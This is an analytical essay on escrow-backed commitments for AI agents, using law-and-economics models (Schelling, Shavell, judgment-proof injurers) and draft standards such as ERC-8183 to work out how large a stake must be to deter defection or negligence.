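# Collateral limits and judgment-proof agents in escrow-backed commitments

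## Escrow, stakes and the limit on what they can bind

An escrow-backed commitment is a promise secured by assets in escrow, meaning that a third party or a computer program holds them and releases them only on stated conditions. A party that breaks its promise loses the assets. Tenants' deposits work this way, and developers now build similar arrangements for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and handle money with little supervision. The limits of these arrangements are partly an old question in law and economics, which has long studied people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. An agent that has put up a small sum but can do large damage is in much the same position.

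Suppose a client hires an AI agent to manage $100,000 for a year, trading within agreed limits and returning the balance at the end. The operator, a person or firm, runs the agent and usually owns any assets the agent posts. Before the client hands over the $100,000, $20,000 of the operator's money goes into escrow as the stake, written S. If the agent keeps the promise, the operator gets the stake back. Breaking the promise is called defection, and if it is established, the operator loses some or all of the stake. On blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, automatic forfeiture of this kind is called slashing.

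### How a forfeit makes a promise believable

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses an example that shows why a party might tie up money. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so convinces nobody. He can change this by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying more than $16,000 would then gain him less than $4,000 and cost him $5,000, so his claim has become true. Economists call it commitment when a party changes its own incentives in advance, where the other side can see it, so that keeping its word becomes its best course.

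The size of the forfeit matters a great deal. If the bet were for only $2,000, the buyer would still come out ahead at any price below $18,000, and a seller who worked this out would ask for nearly that much. Schelling also noted that the seller can undermine the scheme by offering the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to fixed rules. It avoids this weakness as long as nobody can rewrite the rules. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes such a program as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation, the second submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the program checks the proof and pays.

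Most of what the client in the running example cares about cannot be proved this way. Anyone can inspect trades on the ledger, but a payment to the operator from somebody who wanted the agent to buy a particular asset may happen off-chain, meaning outside the ledger. The smart contract can react to that payment only through an oracle, which is a person, vote or system that supplies it with outside facts. The same difficulty arises in punishing misconduct by a blockchain's own validators, the computers that validate transactions. *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, published on the research blog of a16z crypto, a venture investor in the field, contrasts two kinds of misconduct. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger leaves evidence that a program can check. There is no such evidence when a validator quietly refuses to process somebody's transactions, so punishing it takes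 something like a general agreement among the other participants.

A defection may go undetected or unproven. The forfeiture probability, q, is the chance that a defection is detected, proved and followed by loss of the stake.

### Three claims in one phrase

The common summary that a commitment binds only up to the value posted combines three claims, about punishment, temptation and repayment, which are not equally true.

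The escrow can take at most $20,000 from the operator, because a program cannot transfer what it does not hold. The operator might still lose more if a court awards damages or future clients stay away. The $20,000 is therefore a limit on the whole penalty only where nothing outside the escrow can impose a loss on the operator.

The claim about temptation is that the promise is credible only if the agent stands to lose more by defecting than it would gain. The gain from defection, g, is what the agent gets by defecting beyond what it would get by keeping the promise, before any penalty. Here "up to the value posted" is too generous. If forfeiture is certain, a $20,000 stake outweighs a gain of $15,000. If only half of all defections lead to forfeiture, the expected loss is $10,000 and the same temptation wins. (The exact stake that a given temptation calls for is a matter of simple algebra,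 which comes next.)

Repayment depends instead on the harm h that the agent's conduct causes to others. The client can recover at most $20,000 of that harm from the stake.

If the agent sends the whole $100,000 to a wallet that the operator controls, these differences hardly matter. The operator's gain and the client's loss are both $100,000, the stake is too small to deter the theft, and the client gets back a fifth of the loss. Most people probably have theft in mind, which may be why the three claims are so easily mistaken for one.

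In a different defection, the promoter of a nearly worthless token pays the operator $3,000 to have the agent buy it, and the client loses $60,000. As long as the forfeiture probability is above 15 percent, the expected loss of stake exceeds the bribe, so the promise not to do this is credible. The client is still badly covered, because if the agent buys the same token by mistake, with no bribe, the client bears $40,000 of the loss.

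A stake can also be large enough to compensate the client but too small to deter the operator. Suppose the agent pledges the client's money for a few days as security for the operator's own trade, which earns the operator $30,000 and costs the client $10,000 in charges and missed opportunities. Even certain loss of the stake wouldn't deter this, though the escrow could repay the client in full with $10,000 left over.

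Forfeiture also punishes without repaying when the money does not go to the victim. In a16z crypto's worked examples, the protocol burns (destroys) slashed tokens. Under that rule, the operator in the running example would lose $20,000 and the client would receive nothing. This can weaken deterrence too, because Schelling's point about buying off the third party applies here. If forfeiture depends on the client's complaint, a client who gets nothing from the stake has little reason to complain, and the operator could buy the client's silence for a small sum.

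The legal counterpart of a stake is a rule that requires people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may do something dangerous. Economists who study such rules distinguish between their purposes. Shavell (2005) analyses their effect on incentives and treats better compensation for victims as another rationale. A stake can be adequate for one purpose and useless for the other, so whether $20,000 is enough depends on what the stake is for.

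### Limited liability and the judgment-proof party

Limited liability is a legal or practical limit on what anyone can make a party pay. The legal limit protects shareholders, who can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its remaining debts. The practical limit applies even without a statute, because a court cannot collect money that a defendant does not have.

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. The condition depends on the size of the harm, so even a rich firm can be judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. In the standard illustration, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. The term also applies to fines. Pommey (2026) uses it for people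 whose final wealth cannot cover the penalties that a regulator sets.

In the running example, if the escrow is all that anyone can recover, the operator loses the same $20,000 whether the client loses $25,000 or $100,000. Any harm beyond the escrowed amount costs the party causing it nothing more. This also weakens the motive to take care to avoid accidents, an effect analyzed in detail in Shavell's model.

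Being unable to pay is different from being hard to catch. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that earlier writers used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and they propose separating insolvency from the problem of apprehension. In an escrow, insolvency is a matter of S and apprehension is a matter of q. The two interact because a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but not when the party is judgment-proof and has no money left to pay the increase.

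### Why the limit matters for AI agents

Xu argues that the smart contract is the only means of enforcement against a software agent, because the agent cannot be sued, cannot be fined "in any meaningful way" and starts without assets. This is too broad, since many agents have an identifiable operator whom a client can sue. But it is nearly true when the operator is anonymous or is a shell company with no money. The only penalties are then the loss of the stake and of any future business.

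Computer scientists who train agents to make agreements with each other can assume that this difficulty does not arise. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. One agent may propose a contract, a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the situation and each agent's actions. The contract takes effect if all the agents accept it.

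Their opening example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each, but if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, so cooperating becomes the better choice in every case. If the players could pay no more than 0.5, defecting would still be worth 0.5 more, and the contract would not change their best choice.

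The main theorem in the paper leaves ample room on this score. It covers games in which everything is observable, and it says that every equilibrium (roughly, a stable pattern from which no agent gains by departing at any stage) yields the highest possible total reward, provided that the agents can choose among all contracts with transfers up to

R_max / (1 − γ).

R_max bounds the reward an agent can get in one step of the game, and γ, a number below 1, is the discount on each further step. The expression is the infinite sum R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + ..., which is the most an agent could collect over the whole game. If γ is 0.99, it comes to a hundred times R_max. An agent can owe this much without having it. The ceilings in the experiments are lower but still high. In Harvest, a game where apples grow back more slowly once agents have thinned out a patch, an apple is worth 1 and the contract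 can charge up to 10 for taking one from a thin patch.

Christoffersen and colleagues explicitly assume perfect enforcement. The contract alters the rewards directly, so there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". In the terms used here, q is 1 and S is as large as it needs to be. This is a reasonable way to find out what contracts could achieve if they were always enforced. Christoffersen and colleagues also acknowledge that capping transfers, which a designer might do for fairness, could reduce total welfare. But their assumption makes the results little help in predicting what an agent would do if it had $20,000 in escrow and could gain $100,000 by breaking the contract.

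Existing payment systems for agents offer much weaker enforcement. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets out a common form of escrow for jobs that agents perform. The client locks up the payment, the provider submits the work, and a single evaluator named in advance decides whether the smart contract pays the provider or refunds the client. If the deadline passes before the evaluator decides, the client can reclaim the payment. The evaluator serves as the oracle, and may be the client itself or another smart contract. The standard has no procedure for disputes or appeals.

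This escrow holds the client's payment, and the provider posts no stake. If the agent in the running example charged $1,000 for the year, an ERC-8183 escrow would hold that $1,000, and a dishonest agent would lose its fee.

The draft describes an optional add-on for jobs in which the client hands over capital, such as swapping one token for another. The program forwards the capital to the provider when the client funds the job, and the provider must deposit the purchased tokens before it can submit the work. A provider that never submits keeps the capital, and the client recovers only the fee at the deadline. If the provider deposits the tokens but the evaluator rejects the work, the tokens go back to the provider, and the draft's example has no step that returns the client's capital. A commenter on the discussion thread for *ERC-8183* raised the related problem that a single cycle of funding,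 submission and evaluation suits many tasks but fits badly with managing a yield strategy, which is close to what the agent in the running example does.

Bryan Lim, who co-wrote ERC-8183, also worked on *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which separates the fee from the principal, the client's own money that an agent must control before anyone can judge the result. *Quantifying Trust* argues that escrow is enough for the fee but not for the principal, which is mainly exposed before evaluation. To cover the principal, it adds an underwriter, who charges a premium, promises to repay specified losses up to a limit, and may require the provider to post collateral.

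In their worked example, an agent exchanges $10 of a client's money for a $2 fee, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. These toy figures are meant to illustrate the sequence of steps, but they also show that a client can be repaid even when the agent isn't deterred. An agent that kept the $10 would give up the $2 fee and forfeit the $1 collateral, leaving it $7 better off than an honest one. The client could still get the full $10 back, mostly from the underwriter, if the policy covers this kind of loss and its limit is high enough.

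Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a market in which agents can abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new identity, and in which a platform may require each agent to stake a fixed share of the money it handles. They consider only stakes smaller than the share the agent could take, and call this the only economically relevant case. The running example is such a case, since the agent stakes 20 percent of the money and could take all of it. In their model, the rest of the incentive to behave honestly must come from the cost of starting over and the future business that a good record attracts.

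## How large a stake must be to deter defection

A stake smaller than the sum an agent could steal leaves some of the temptation in place. To see how much would remove all of it, suppose the operator is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble only by its average result. If it defects, it collects the gain g and has a chance q of losing the stake S. On average it comes out ahead by g − qS, compared with keeping its promise. The stake therefore deters it when

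qS ≥ g, or equivalently S ≥ g/q.

This assumes that the operator keeps the gain even when somebody catches it. If a court or the escrow can take the gain back, the operator enjoys it only when it escapes, which happens with probability 1 − q. The condition is then easier to meet:

qS ≥ (1 − q)g.

Suppose the operator earns $30,000 by pledging the client's money as security for its own trade, and 60 percent of such breaches lead to forfeiture. If the operator keeps its profit regardless, the stake must be $50,000. If it has to hand over the profit when caught, $20,000 is enough. The difference between the two stakes always equals the profit, g, whatever the probability of forfeiture, q. The $20,000 stake in the running example is therefore just enough to deter this breach, but only if someone can recover the profit.

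In *ECO/CPO-DAG*, Cochinescu (2026) derives both conditions for supply chains in which firms post stakes behind signed records about their goods. He treats the larger stake as the safer target because, by the time anyone proves a fraud, the buyer may have installed the counterfeit part and the payment may have cleared. The same caution makes sense for an agent that can send money to an anonymous wallet in seconds.

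Neither condition contains the harm h, which may be far larger than the gain. They also leave out future income. An operator that expects to lose business as well as its stake can be deterred by a smaller stake, and so can a risk-averse one. Collusion can lower or raise the required stake. If three firms commit one fraud together and share a single gain, Cochinescu calculates that each needs only a third of the usual stake. But firms that cover for one another lower q, which raises the requirement again.

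The required stake rises sharply as q falls. When q is 10 percent, the same $30,000 gain requires a stake of $300,000 if the operator keeps the gain, and when q is zero no stake is large enough. In Cochinescu's own system, q is zero for a firm that lies consistently, because the system penalizes only firms whose signed claims contradict each other.

### Mistakes and holding costs

Honest operators can also lose their stake S if whoever judges breaches makes mistakes. If this happens with probability e, and a defector loses its stake with probability q, an operator's expected loss is eS if it is honest and qS if it defects. Only the difference gives it a reason to be honest. If a defector keeps its gain g even when it is caught, the condition for deterrence becomes (q − e)S ≥ g.

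*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which smaller manipulations require much larger stakes, relative to the gain, because they are harder to detect. The oracles report soil-carbon readings from noisy sensors, and a statistical test wrongly flags 5 percent of honest reports. When a manipulation is as large as the typical reading, the test catches 29.4 percent of cases and the stake must be 4.1 times the gain. At a fifth of that size, the test catches 7.7 percent, only slightly more than the share of honest reports it flags, and the stake must be 36.8 times the gain.

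In the running example, a 5 percent error rate would raise the required stake from $50,000 to about $54,500. An honest operator would also expect to lose about $2,700 of the stake to mistaken verdicts, and would presumably charge the client for this loss.

Even without mistakes, escrow costs the operator money, because the operator cannot use the stake elsewhere. At 5 percent a year, holding $50,000 costs about $205 for 30 days, which seems modest for preventing a $30,000 betrayal, but $2,500 for the full year of the running example. If the operator charges $1,000 for the year's work, it would lose money by being honest. Even the $20,000 stake would use up the whole fee, unless the escrow paid interest.

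Gatta and colleagues restrict their model so that the fee always exceeds the cost of staking. They warn that without this restriction, a large enough stake could make more agents prefer to defect, because honest work would become less attractive.

### When a small stake still helps

When the gain from defecting is a single known amount, a stake that is too small does not deter defection at all. Suppose the gain, g, is $30,000 and the probability of losing the stake after defecting, q, is 60 percent. A $40,000 stake then imposes an expected loss of $24,000, so the operator still defects and gains $6,000 on average. Raising the stake from zero to $49,000 would not change its decision, because the expected loss does not match the gain until the stake reaches $50,000.

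Usually nobody knows the temptation g in advance. Suppose that in a given month it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $60,000. With the same q, a $20,000 stake deters the operator whenever the temptation is below $12,000, which is a fifth of the time. A $40,000 stake deters the operator two fifths of the time, and a $100,000 stake always does. Each extra dollar up to $100,000 makes deterrence slightly more likely, so a stake can be worth having even if it is too small to deter the operator when the temptation is greatest.

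This assumes that circumstances, not the operator, determine how large the temptation is. An operator that can choose how much of the client's $100,000 to steal will take all of it if it would lose the same stake with the same probability whatever the amount.

### An escrow with two deposits

Under favorable conditions the stake can be tiny. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a way to sell a digital file in which, according to its proof, any deposits above zero make honesty the best course for both sides.

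The seller publishes a smart contract containing the price and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the file and that practically no other file shares. The seller pays a deposit into the contract, and the buyer then pays in the price and a second deposit. The seller signs the file, encrypts it so that only the buyer can read it, and sends it. The buyer computes the hash and either accepts the file or submits the signed version to the smart contract with a complaint.

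If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the contract checks the hash itself. A seller who sent the wrong file loses its deposit, and the buyer gets everything back. A buyer who complained without reason loses its deposit, and the seller gets the price. The contract burns the lost deposit, apart from what it needs to pay for the check. If the buyer never replies, all the money stays locked for good.

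Suppose the file is worth $120 to the buyer, the price is $100 and each deposit is $10. Backward induction starts with the last move, which here is the buyer's. If the right file arrives, the buyer gains $20 by accepting it. Complaining or staying silent would forfeit the deposit and reduce that gain to $10, so the buyer accepts. If a wrong file arrives with the seller's signature on it, the buyer breaks even by complaining and loses $110 by staying silent, so the buyer complains. The seller can foresee these responses and sends the right file, because it earns $100 while a wrong one loses $10.

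The same reasoning would work with deposits of $1. The hash makes detection certain, and the price is still in escrow when the buyer complains, so the seller cannot keep any gain. When q = 1, the condition for a recoverable gain becomes S ≥ 0, and a positive deposit is needed only to break ties.

The proof has a gap, though. The seller can also send unsigned garbage, and the buyer then cannot show where it came from. If the buyer forwards it to the contract, the contract burns both deposits and the price, leaving the buyer $110 down. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari treat forwarding as the buyer's honest reply and do not consider a buyer who accepts the garbage. That buyer would recover its deposit and be only $100 down, while the seller would collect the full price.

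A buyer who cares only about money would therefore accept, and the seller would earn as much by sending garbage as by sending the file. Honesty is then no longer the only equilibrium, and if delivering the real file costs the seller anything, the seller does better by cheating. Larger deposits, which Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari suggest to strengthen the protocol, make this problem worse because the buyer has more to lose by complaining.

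### A stake for a $100,000 task

Most work that people would give to an agent has no hash that the client knows in advance. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain economy for AI agents and calculate how much an agent should lock up before it takes on a task worth $100,000. They start from detection rates for different types of check:

| Misconduct | Comparing hashes | Three agents repeat the work and two must agree | Human review |
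|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting a different output | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Correct format but wrong meaning | About 0% | 33–67% | 70–90% |
| Manipulating resource use | About 0% | About 0% | 20–40% |
| Deliberate slowness | About 0% | 67% | 90% or more |

In Ruan and Zhang's main calculation, three other agents check work that has the correct format but the wrong meaning. Each honest checker notices the problem half the time, so the chance that at least one of three notices is 87.5 percent. If one checker is colluding with the cheat, the chance falls to 75 percent. Two colluders control the vote, so the chance of detection is zero. Ruan and Zhang assume that each checker has a 12 percent chance of being willing to collude, which gives an average detection rate of 80.5 percent.

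They also assume that a detected cheat loses only 33 percent of its stake. If the cheat could gain the full value of the task, the required stake is

$100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000.

Partial slashing accounts for most of the excess over $100,000. If the agent lost its whole stake, about $124,000 would be enough.

Holding $376,000 in escrow for one day costs about $52 at 5 percent a year. The cost is low because the task is short, and over a year it would be nearly $19,000. The agent must also have the $376,000 to begin with. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this requirement could concentrate work among well-funded operators and suggest that smaller agents might pool their stakes.

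All of these figures come from a model's assumptions, not from measurements of how agents behave. In one formula, for instance, a registration deposit worth about $2.50 cuts the share of willing colluders from 90 percent to 12 percent. Ruan and Zhang say they assumed the formula's parameters and intend to calibrate them later. They recommend tripling the stake, to about $1.13 million, partly to allow for errors in the detection rate.

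Some of the errors could be large. If the checkers all make the same mistakes, as they might when they run on the same AI model, Ruan and Zhang's required stake rises to about $631,000. Even if their mistakes are independent, the 80.5 percent average detection rate looks too high, because it assumes that one honest objection exposes the cheat, although the smart contract accepts work that two of the three checkers approve. If two checkers had to notice the problem, the average detection rate would be about 41 percent and the required stake about $740,000.

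The paper acknowledges that the stakes in its prototype are so small they would deter only gains below about ten cents, and that no stake deters misconduct that every check misses.

### How people respond to an inadequate escrow

In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tested whether the size of an escrow matters as the inequality predicts. Their subjects were mainly undergraduates in London and Exeter. In each round, an investor had 2 points and could keep them or invest them with another player, the allocator. Invested points quadrupled to 8, and the allocator then either split them evenly or kept them all. Keeping them all earned the allocator 4 more points than splitting them.

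Before the investor decided, the allocator placed 0, 3 or 6 points in escrow, which he forfeited if he kept the proceeds. Forfeiture was automatic, so q was 1. Only the 6-point escrow was large enough to remove the temptation.

Everyone began with five rounds without escrow. Ten more rounds followed under one of five sets of rules. One group continued without escrow. In two groups the allocator chose the amount, from either 0 and 3 or 0, 3 and 6, and in two others the computer set it from the same options. The main results for those ten rounds were:

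| Escrow | Largest amount possible | Who set the amount | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nobody | 40% | 41% |
| 3 | 3 | Allocator | 59% | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | Computer | 59% | 43% |
| 3 | 6 | Allocator | 23% | 38% |
| 3 | 6 | Computer | 32% | 35% |
| 6 | 6 | Allocator | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | 6 | Computer | 100% | 95% |

An adequate escrow deterred defection almost perfectly. Allocators who could choose a 6-point escrow did so 76 percent of the time, which made sense because they got the escrow back and earned 4 points from an investor who might otherwise have stayed away.

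The 3-point escrow is more worrying. When it was the largest amount possible, investors trusted allocators who posted it more than they trusted allocators in the group without escrow, but both were about equally likely to keep everything. An investor with a 39 percent chance of receiving 4 points earns about 1.6 on average, less than the 2 points he started with. Investors learned from this, and investment declined over the ten rounds. In the group where allocators chose between 0 and 3, splitting fell from about half of all cases to none.

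The participants were students playing for around £10, so the percentages are weak evidence of what an AI agent or its operator would do. But the investors' mistake seems easy to repeat. A client who sees that an agent has posted a stake may take it as a sign of good faith without checking whether the stake exceeds what the agent could gain by defecting.

### Who should receive a forfeited stake

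In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, forfeited points disappeared instead of going to the investor. This did not weaken the deterrent, because an allocator who kept the proceeds lost 6 points either way. Deterrence depends on how much the stake is worth to the party that gives it. A separate problem arises if the stake is valuable to the party that would receive it, since that party may want the promise to fail.

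In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson considered a king who must hand over one of his two daughters as a hostage to secure a promise. If the king loves them equally, Williamson argued, he should choose the one the other side would less like to keep. He has just as much reason to honor his promise, and the other side has less reason to look for a pretext to keep her.

The client in the running example could also gain from a breach or a false complaint. Suppose the operator posts $50,000, all of which goes to the client after a breach. If a false complaint has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, it is worth $2,500 to the client on average. The client might also provoke a real breach, for instance by giving instructions that the agent can follow only by exceeding its trading limits. Requiring a deposit with each complaint, lost if the complaint fails, helps against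 false claims. By the same algebra that sets the operator's stake, a deposit of about $2,630 would make the false complaint unprofitable.

Burning the stake removes this temptation but lowers q, since the client then has little reason to complain. Developers of ERC-8183, the draft standard for agent jobs, are now debating this choice. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) opposes burning and proposes paying the stake to the harmed party, up to the damage an adjudicator finds. Clients could then hire unknown agents without relying on reputation, and nobody would profit from being wronged. Moonbeam has an interest in the outcome because it is developing a product that guarantees agent jobs. It had not yet deployed its escrow contracts when it published the proposal.

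The cap on what the client receives is sensible, but it must not also limit what the operator loses. In the pledging example, the operator gains $30,000 and the client loses $10,000. If the operator forfeits only the client's $10,000 and gets the other $40,000 back, its expected loss at a q of 60 percent is $6,000, so it will defect. To deter it, the operator must also lose the remaining $40,000, which can be paid to a third party or destroyed. Ruan and Zhang's design divides slashed stakes between a common treasury and an insurance pool, which would avoid giving the client a windfall.

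Part of the forfeited stake could also reward whoever proves the breach. Cochinescu favors this because monitoring is costly and few people will do it for nothing, but he notes that a cheat could have a friend make the challenge. Suppose the challenger receives half of a $50,000 stake. An operator that gained $30,000 from a breach could have a friend report it, recover $25,000 through him and finish $5,000 ahead for certain. A smaller reward, with the rest of the stake burned or sent to a pool, makes this less attractive.

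Whether anyone will use these procedures is uncertain. Moonbeam cites a participant in the ERC-8183 discussion who counted twelve requests for dispute resolution on a ledger with 96,475 registered agents. The low count may mean that clients rarely check the work, but many of the agents may have been inactive, or their clients may have been satisfied.

Commenters on the draft by Crapis and colleagues have suggested several additions. One would let two out of three reviewers decide disputes over an agent's bond. Another would separate punishment from compensation, so that when an evaluator loses its own stake for a bad decision, the client could cite that loss as evidence in a claim for compensation. A further comment describes a simple way around the existing procedure, in which one person uses two addresses to act as both provider and evaluator. The evaluator approves the work, the escrow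 pays the provider and the client receives nothing. If that evaluator also decided whether the provider had defected, q would be zero, and it would make no difference who was supposed to receive the stake.

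## Why a party with too little to lose takes too little care

An operator can lose a client's money without cheating anyone. It might skip a test of the agent's trading software or leave the agent running unattended overnight, and the client's $100,000 could be gone by morning. The operator gains only the money it saves on precautions, which it keeps whether or not anything goes wrong. Here the stake has to make the operator spend enough on preventing a loss that would fall mostly on someone else.

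### How much care an injurer chooses

Shavell's 1986 article, the source of the $30,000 illustration, models this choice. An injurer, meaning anyone whose activity might harm others, chooses a level of care x, measured by what it costs. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care increases, but each further unit of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h. Under strict liability, the injurer owes h whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was, but it can pay no more than its assets, y. If it is risk-neutral, it chooses x to minimize

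x + p(x) · min(h, y).

The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, and the efficient level of care minimizes it. An injurer whose assets cover the harm faces this same total, so it chooses efficient care. An injurer with smaller assets stops adding care when another dollar spent on it would reduce its own expected payment by less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still reduce the expected harm to others by more than a dollar.

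Suppose that the accident risk is p(x) = 0.2e^(−x/10), where x is spending on care, and that an accident causes harm h = 1,000. Without any care, the risk is 20 percent. The first unit of care lowers it by about 2 percentage points, which is worth about 20 to an injurer that would have to pay the full 1,000 but only about 1 to an injurer that owns 50. Since that unit costs 1, the second injurer would just break even and takes no care. An injurer with assets y between 50 and 1,000 chooses x = 10 ln(y/50).

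| Injurer's assets | Care | Accident risk | Expected cost to the injurer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 10% | 16.9 | 106.9 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 5% | 23.9 | 63.9 |
| 368 | 20.0 | 2.7% | 30.0 | 47.1 |
| 1,000 or more | 30.0 | 1% | 40.0 | 40.0 |

An injurer with assets of 100 spends 23 less on care than one that can pay in full, which raises the expected harm by 90.

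If each unit stands for $100, the harm is the loss of the client's $100,000, and the third row describes an operator with a $20,000 stake and no other assets that anyone can seize. The operator spends about $1,390 on precautions instead of $3,000, and the risk of losing the client's money is 5 percent instead of 1 percent. If only 60 percent of accidents lead to forfeiture, the operator behaves as though the stake were $12,000 and spends about $875, which raises the risk to 8.3 percent.

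When a precaution is all or nothing, a party with too little to lose may skip it entirely. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) describes a homeowner who could spend $90 on clearing snow and ice to avoid a 1 percent chance that a visitor suffers a $20,000 injury. Clearing it prevents $200 of expected harm, so it is well worth the $90. But if a court could collect less than $9,000 from the homeowner, their expected liability is below $90, and they may not clear the snow.

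### Paying only when at fault

Under a negligence rule, the injurer owes nothing if it took due care, which Shavell sets at the efficient level, 30 in the example. An injurer can spend 30 and be free of liability, or spend less and risk its assets. The table's fourth column gives the lowest expected cost of being negligent. With assets of 100, this is 16.9, so the injurer stays negligent and takes the same 6.9 of care as under strict liability. The cost of negligence reaches 30 when assets reach about 368, and from there on the injurer takes due care.

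So the negligence rule secures full care from an injurer that could pay barely more than a third of the harm. The same injurer would take only 20 units of care under strict liability, because ten more would only reduce its chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence they remove its liability altogether.

A poorer injurer may take more care if the law sets a lower standard of care. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that the best standard is the lower of the efficient level of care and the highest level the injurer would meet rather than be negligent. An injurer with assets of 100 would ignore a standard of 30 but meet one just below 16.9, which would reduce the accident risk from 10 percent to 3.7 percent.

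Whoever writes an escrow contract faces the same choice. The contract can make the operator forfeit its stake after any large loss, which resembles strict liability, or only if the operator also skipped precautions listed in the contract. With the figures above, full care requires a stake of $100,000 under the first design and about $36,800 under the second. If the operator has only $20,000 to post, the contract should require precautions costing slightly less than $2,390. The operator would take them, and the risk would be 1.8 percent.

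The calculation may make the second design look better than it is in practice. It assumes that whoever checks the precautions is always right, although most precautions happen off-chain. If only 60 percent of negligent accidents led to forfeiture, the required stake would rise from $36,800 to about $61,300. The client also receives nothing from the stake when an accident happens despite the precautions.

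### Too much of a risky activity

Limited assets also distort an injurer's decision about whether to engage in the activity at all. In the example, an injurer with assets of 100 bears an expected cost of 16.9, so it will engage in the activity whenever doing so earns it more than that. At the level of care it takes, the expected cost to everyone, including the injurer, is 106.9. If the activity is worth 20 to the injurer, the injurer gains about 3 and society as a whole loses about 87. Even with perfect care, the expected cost would be 40, which is more than the activity is worth, so nobody should undertake it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

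Under a negligence rule, even a rich injurer will take on some activities that cost more than they are worth. An injurer that takes due care pays 30 for precautions and nothing for the accidents that still occur, which cost others 10 on average. It will therefore go ahead with an activity worth 35, even though the total cost is 40. An escrow that punishes only skipped precautions has the same defect. It can make an operator run its agent carefully, but it gives the operator too little reason to consider whether an agent should be doing the job.

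### Limiting the damage

In the model so far, care makes accidents less likely but doesn't affect their size. Many precautions for an AI agent would instead make accidents smaller but no less likely. Suppose the operator could install a safeguard that halts trading once the client has lost $40,000. In a crash that would otherwise wipe out the client's $100,000 account, the safeguard saves the client $60,000. The operator saves nothing if it forfeits its whole $20,000 stake for any loss above $20,000.

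Economists have found the same problem in models of accidents. Ganuza and Gomez report a result by Dari Mattiacci and De Geest (2002) for injurers who can separately reduce the likelihood of an accident and its size. Under strict liability, injurers with assets below a high threshold spend nothing on reducing the size, though they may still spend a good deal on prevention.

A contract could reduce this problem by making the operator forfeit a fifth of whatever the client loses, so that it forfeits the full $20,000 stake only if the client loses the whole account. The safeguard would then save the operator $12,000 in a crash. But the operator would have less incentive to avoid small losses, because it would forfeit only $2,000 for a $10,000 loss that the stake could have covered in full.

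### When care comes out of the same assets

There is an exception to the rule that poor injurers take too little care. Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as paying attention while driving, which leaves the injurer's assets untouched. Beard (1990) considered care that costs money, such as a railroad's crossing gates. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simplified version. If the injurer has spent x on care, only y − x is left for the victim, so an injurer that cannot cover the harm minimizes

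x + p(x)(y − x).

Each dollar the injurer spends on care reduces what the victim can collect by a dollar. The injurer would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p(x), so its expected cost per dollar of care is only 1 − p(x). This discount can outweigh the effect of having too little to lose and lead the injurer to take more care than is efficient.

Whether an injurer pays for care out of its assets matters more when accidents are more likely. It makes little difference in the worked example, where an injurer with assets of 100 chooses a care level of 7.2 instead of 6.9. Care exceeds the efficient level there only when assets are between about 1,020 and 1,030, and then by about 0.1. But suppose accidents are common, with p(x) = 0.8e^(−x/40), and each causes harm of 100. The efficient care level is then 27.7. An injurer with assets of 90 would choose 23.5 if care were pure effort,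 but 28.4 if it paid for care out of those assets.

An operator with a stake gets no such discount if nobody can reach its other money after an accident. The stake is locked, so the operator pays for testing and supervision with that other money, and the whole $20,000 remains at risk however much it spends. Each dollar of care then costs the operator a full dollar, and Shavell's simpler version applies.

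In Miceli and Segerson's extended model, a victim sues only if the assets left after the injurer's spending on care and lawyers exceed the victim's own legal costs. If a trial costs each side 30, nobody sues an injurer with assets of 60 or less, and such an injurer takes no care. A somewhat richer injurer may spend money on care only to reduce its remaining assets until a lawsuit is not worth bringing. Outside the model, it could presumably avoid a lawsuit in the same way by paying the money out to its owners, which would not reduce the risk of harm.

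### Evidence from industrial pollution

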